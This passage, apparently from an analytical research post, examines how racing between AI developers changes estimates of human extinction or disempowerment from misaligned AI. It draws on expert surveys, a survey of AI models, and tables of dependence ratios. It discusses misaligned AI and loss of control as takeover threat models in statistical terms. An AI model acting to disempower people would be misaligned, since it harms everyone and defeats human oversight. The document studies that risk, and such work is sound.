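Surveys that ask only for an overall probability of catastrophe can't replace assumed values for each racing scenario. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. These probabilities are unconditional, so they already include each person's beliefs about racing, and the effect of those beliefs can't be separated out. Three people could all say 25 percent for entirely different reasons, as in this illustration with two equally likely scenarios.

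| Respondent | Capability factor (race, coordinated) | Misalignment factor (race, coordinated) | Headline | Independent baseline | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks racing changes nothing | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |
| Thinks racing makes AI sooner and more dangerous | 80%, 40% | 50%, 25% | 25% | 22.5% | 1.11 |
| Thinks developers race only when AI looks safe | 90%, 40% | 20%, 80% | 25% | 32.5% | 0.77 |

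Asking each person for the probability of capable AI by 2100 would help only a little. Dividing the headline estimate by that probability gives the risk of misalignment if capable AI arrives, but only if the estimate covers all futures, including those in which nobody builds such AI. The survey had no question about that overall risk.

The February respondents also gave dates for AGI, and those who expected it sooner tended to report a higher risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). This correlation compares different people's opinions, so it doesn't show that capability and misalignment rise together. Suppose one respondent puts both factors at 30 percent, another puts both at 80 percent, and each believes the two are independent. Capability and misalignment are then perfectly correlated across the two respondents, but both were right to multiply their own figures, and neither headline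 estimate needs correcting.

The dates do suggest that a positive link between capability and racing adds little to the estimate for 2100. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI would be able to automate more than 90 percent of jobs by 2033. Someone with that view probably thinks capable AI is close to certain by 2100. If the capability factor averages 95 percent, the ratio can't exceed about 1.05, so the link could account for at most about 1.3 of the 25 points. It could matter far more in the same person's forecast for 2032.

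Asking about causes doesn't solve the problem either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models a similar question without the 2100 deadline. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in an earlier survey, the median was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

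Each model also had to choose the most likely primary cause from four options. Loss of control over AI received 88 percent of the answers and competitive pressure 10 percent. The prompt included a note that the causes can interact, but each model could choose only the most important one. Racing may still contribute to catastrophes attributed to loss of control, because the two can occur together. In the original two-scenario example, 18 of 100 futures end in catastrophe. All 18 involve misaligned AI, so a respondent could accurately choose loss of control every time, even though 16 of them occur in an intense race.

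The models' agreement isn't much evidence for 10 percent as a headline estimate. Kauk found that 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys or experts, and thinks their answers probably reflect what people have written and choices developers made in training. Averaging the models' 10 percent with the human surveys would therefore count some of the same opinions twice.

### The ratios side by side

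The recalculations multiply different quantities, so their ratios can't be used to rank the estimates by how dangerous racing is. A ratio near 1 can mean that racing has little effect, as in the contest entry, or that capable AI arrives whatever developers do, as in Gan's model at a late horizon. The two rows for Carlsmith use different scenario values, and only the first would change his published headline estimate.

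| Estimate | Independent baseline | With racing mixed in | Dependence ratio | What drives the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, figures read as averages | 5.1% | 8.1% | 1.59 | Five premises rise and fall together, with illustrative gaps of 20 to 30 points |
| Carlsmith, figures read as conditional | 2.9% | 5.1% | 1.76 | The same gaps, but the published 5.1% already includes the dependence |
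| Contest entry, competition as the only link | 26.8% | 27.4% | 1.02 | Competition changes fast takeoff and misalignment only modestly |
| Contest entry, full tree | 26.8% | 30.2% | 1.12 | Fast takeoff goes with misalignment at either level of competition |
| Cappelen and colleagues, moderate optimist | 6.25% | 9.25% | 1.48 | Racing weakens three layers at once (illustrative), if the 50% figures are averages |
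| Gan, 36 months, equal weights | 20.2% | 37.5% | 1.86 | Only the racing labs finish before the horizon |
| Gan, 36 months, weights of 70, 20 and 10% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 1.10 | A race is already likely, and the restrained race also finishes in time |
| Gan, after every takeoff has finished | 40.4% | 40.4% | 1.00 | Capable AI arrives in both scenarios |
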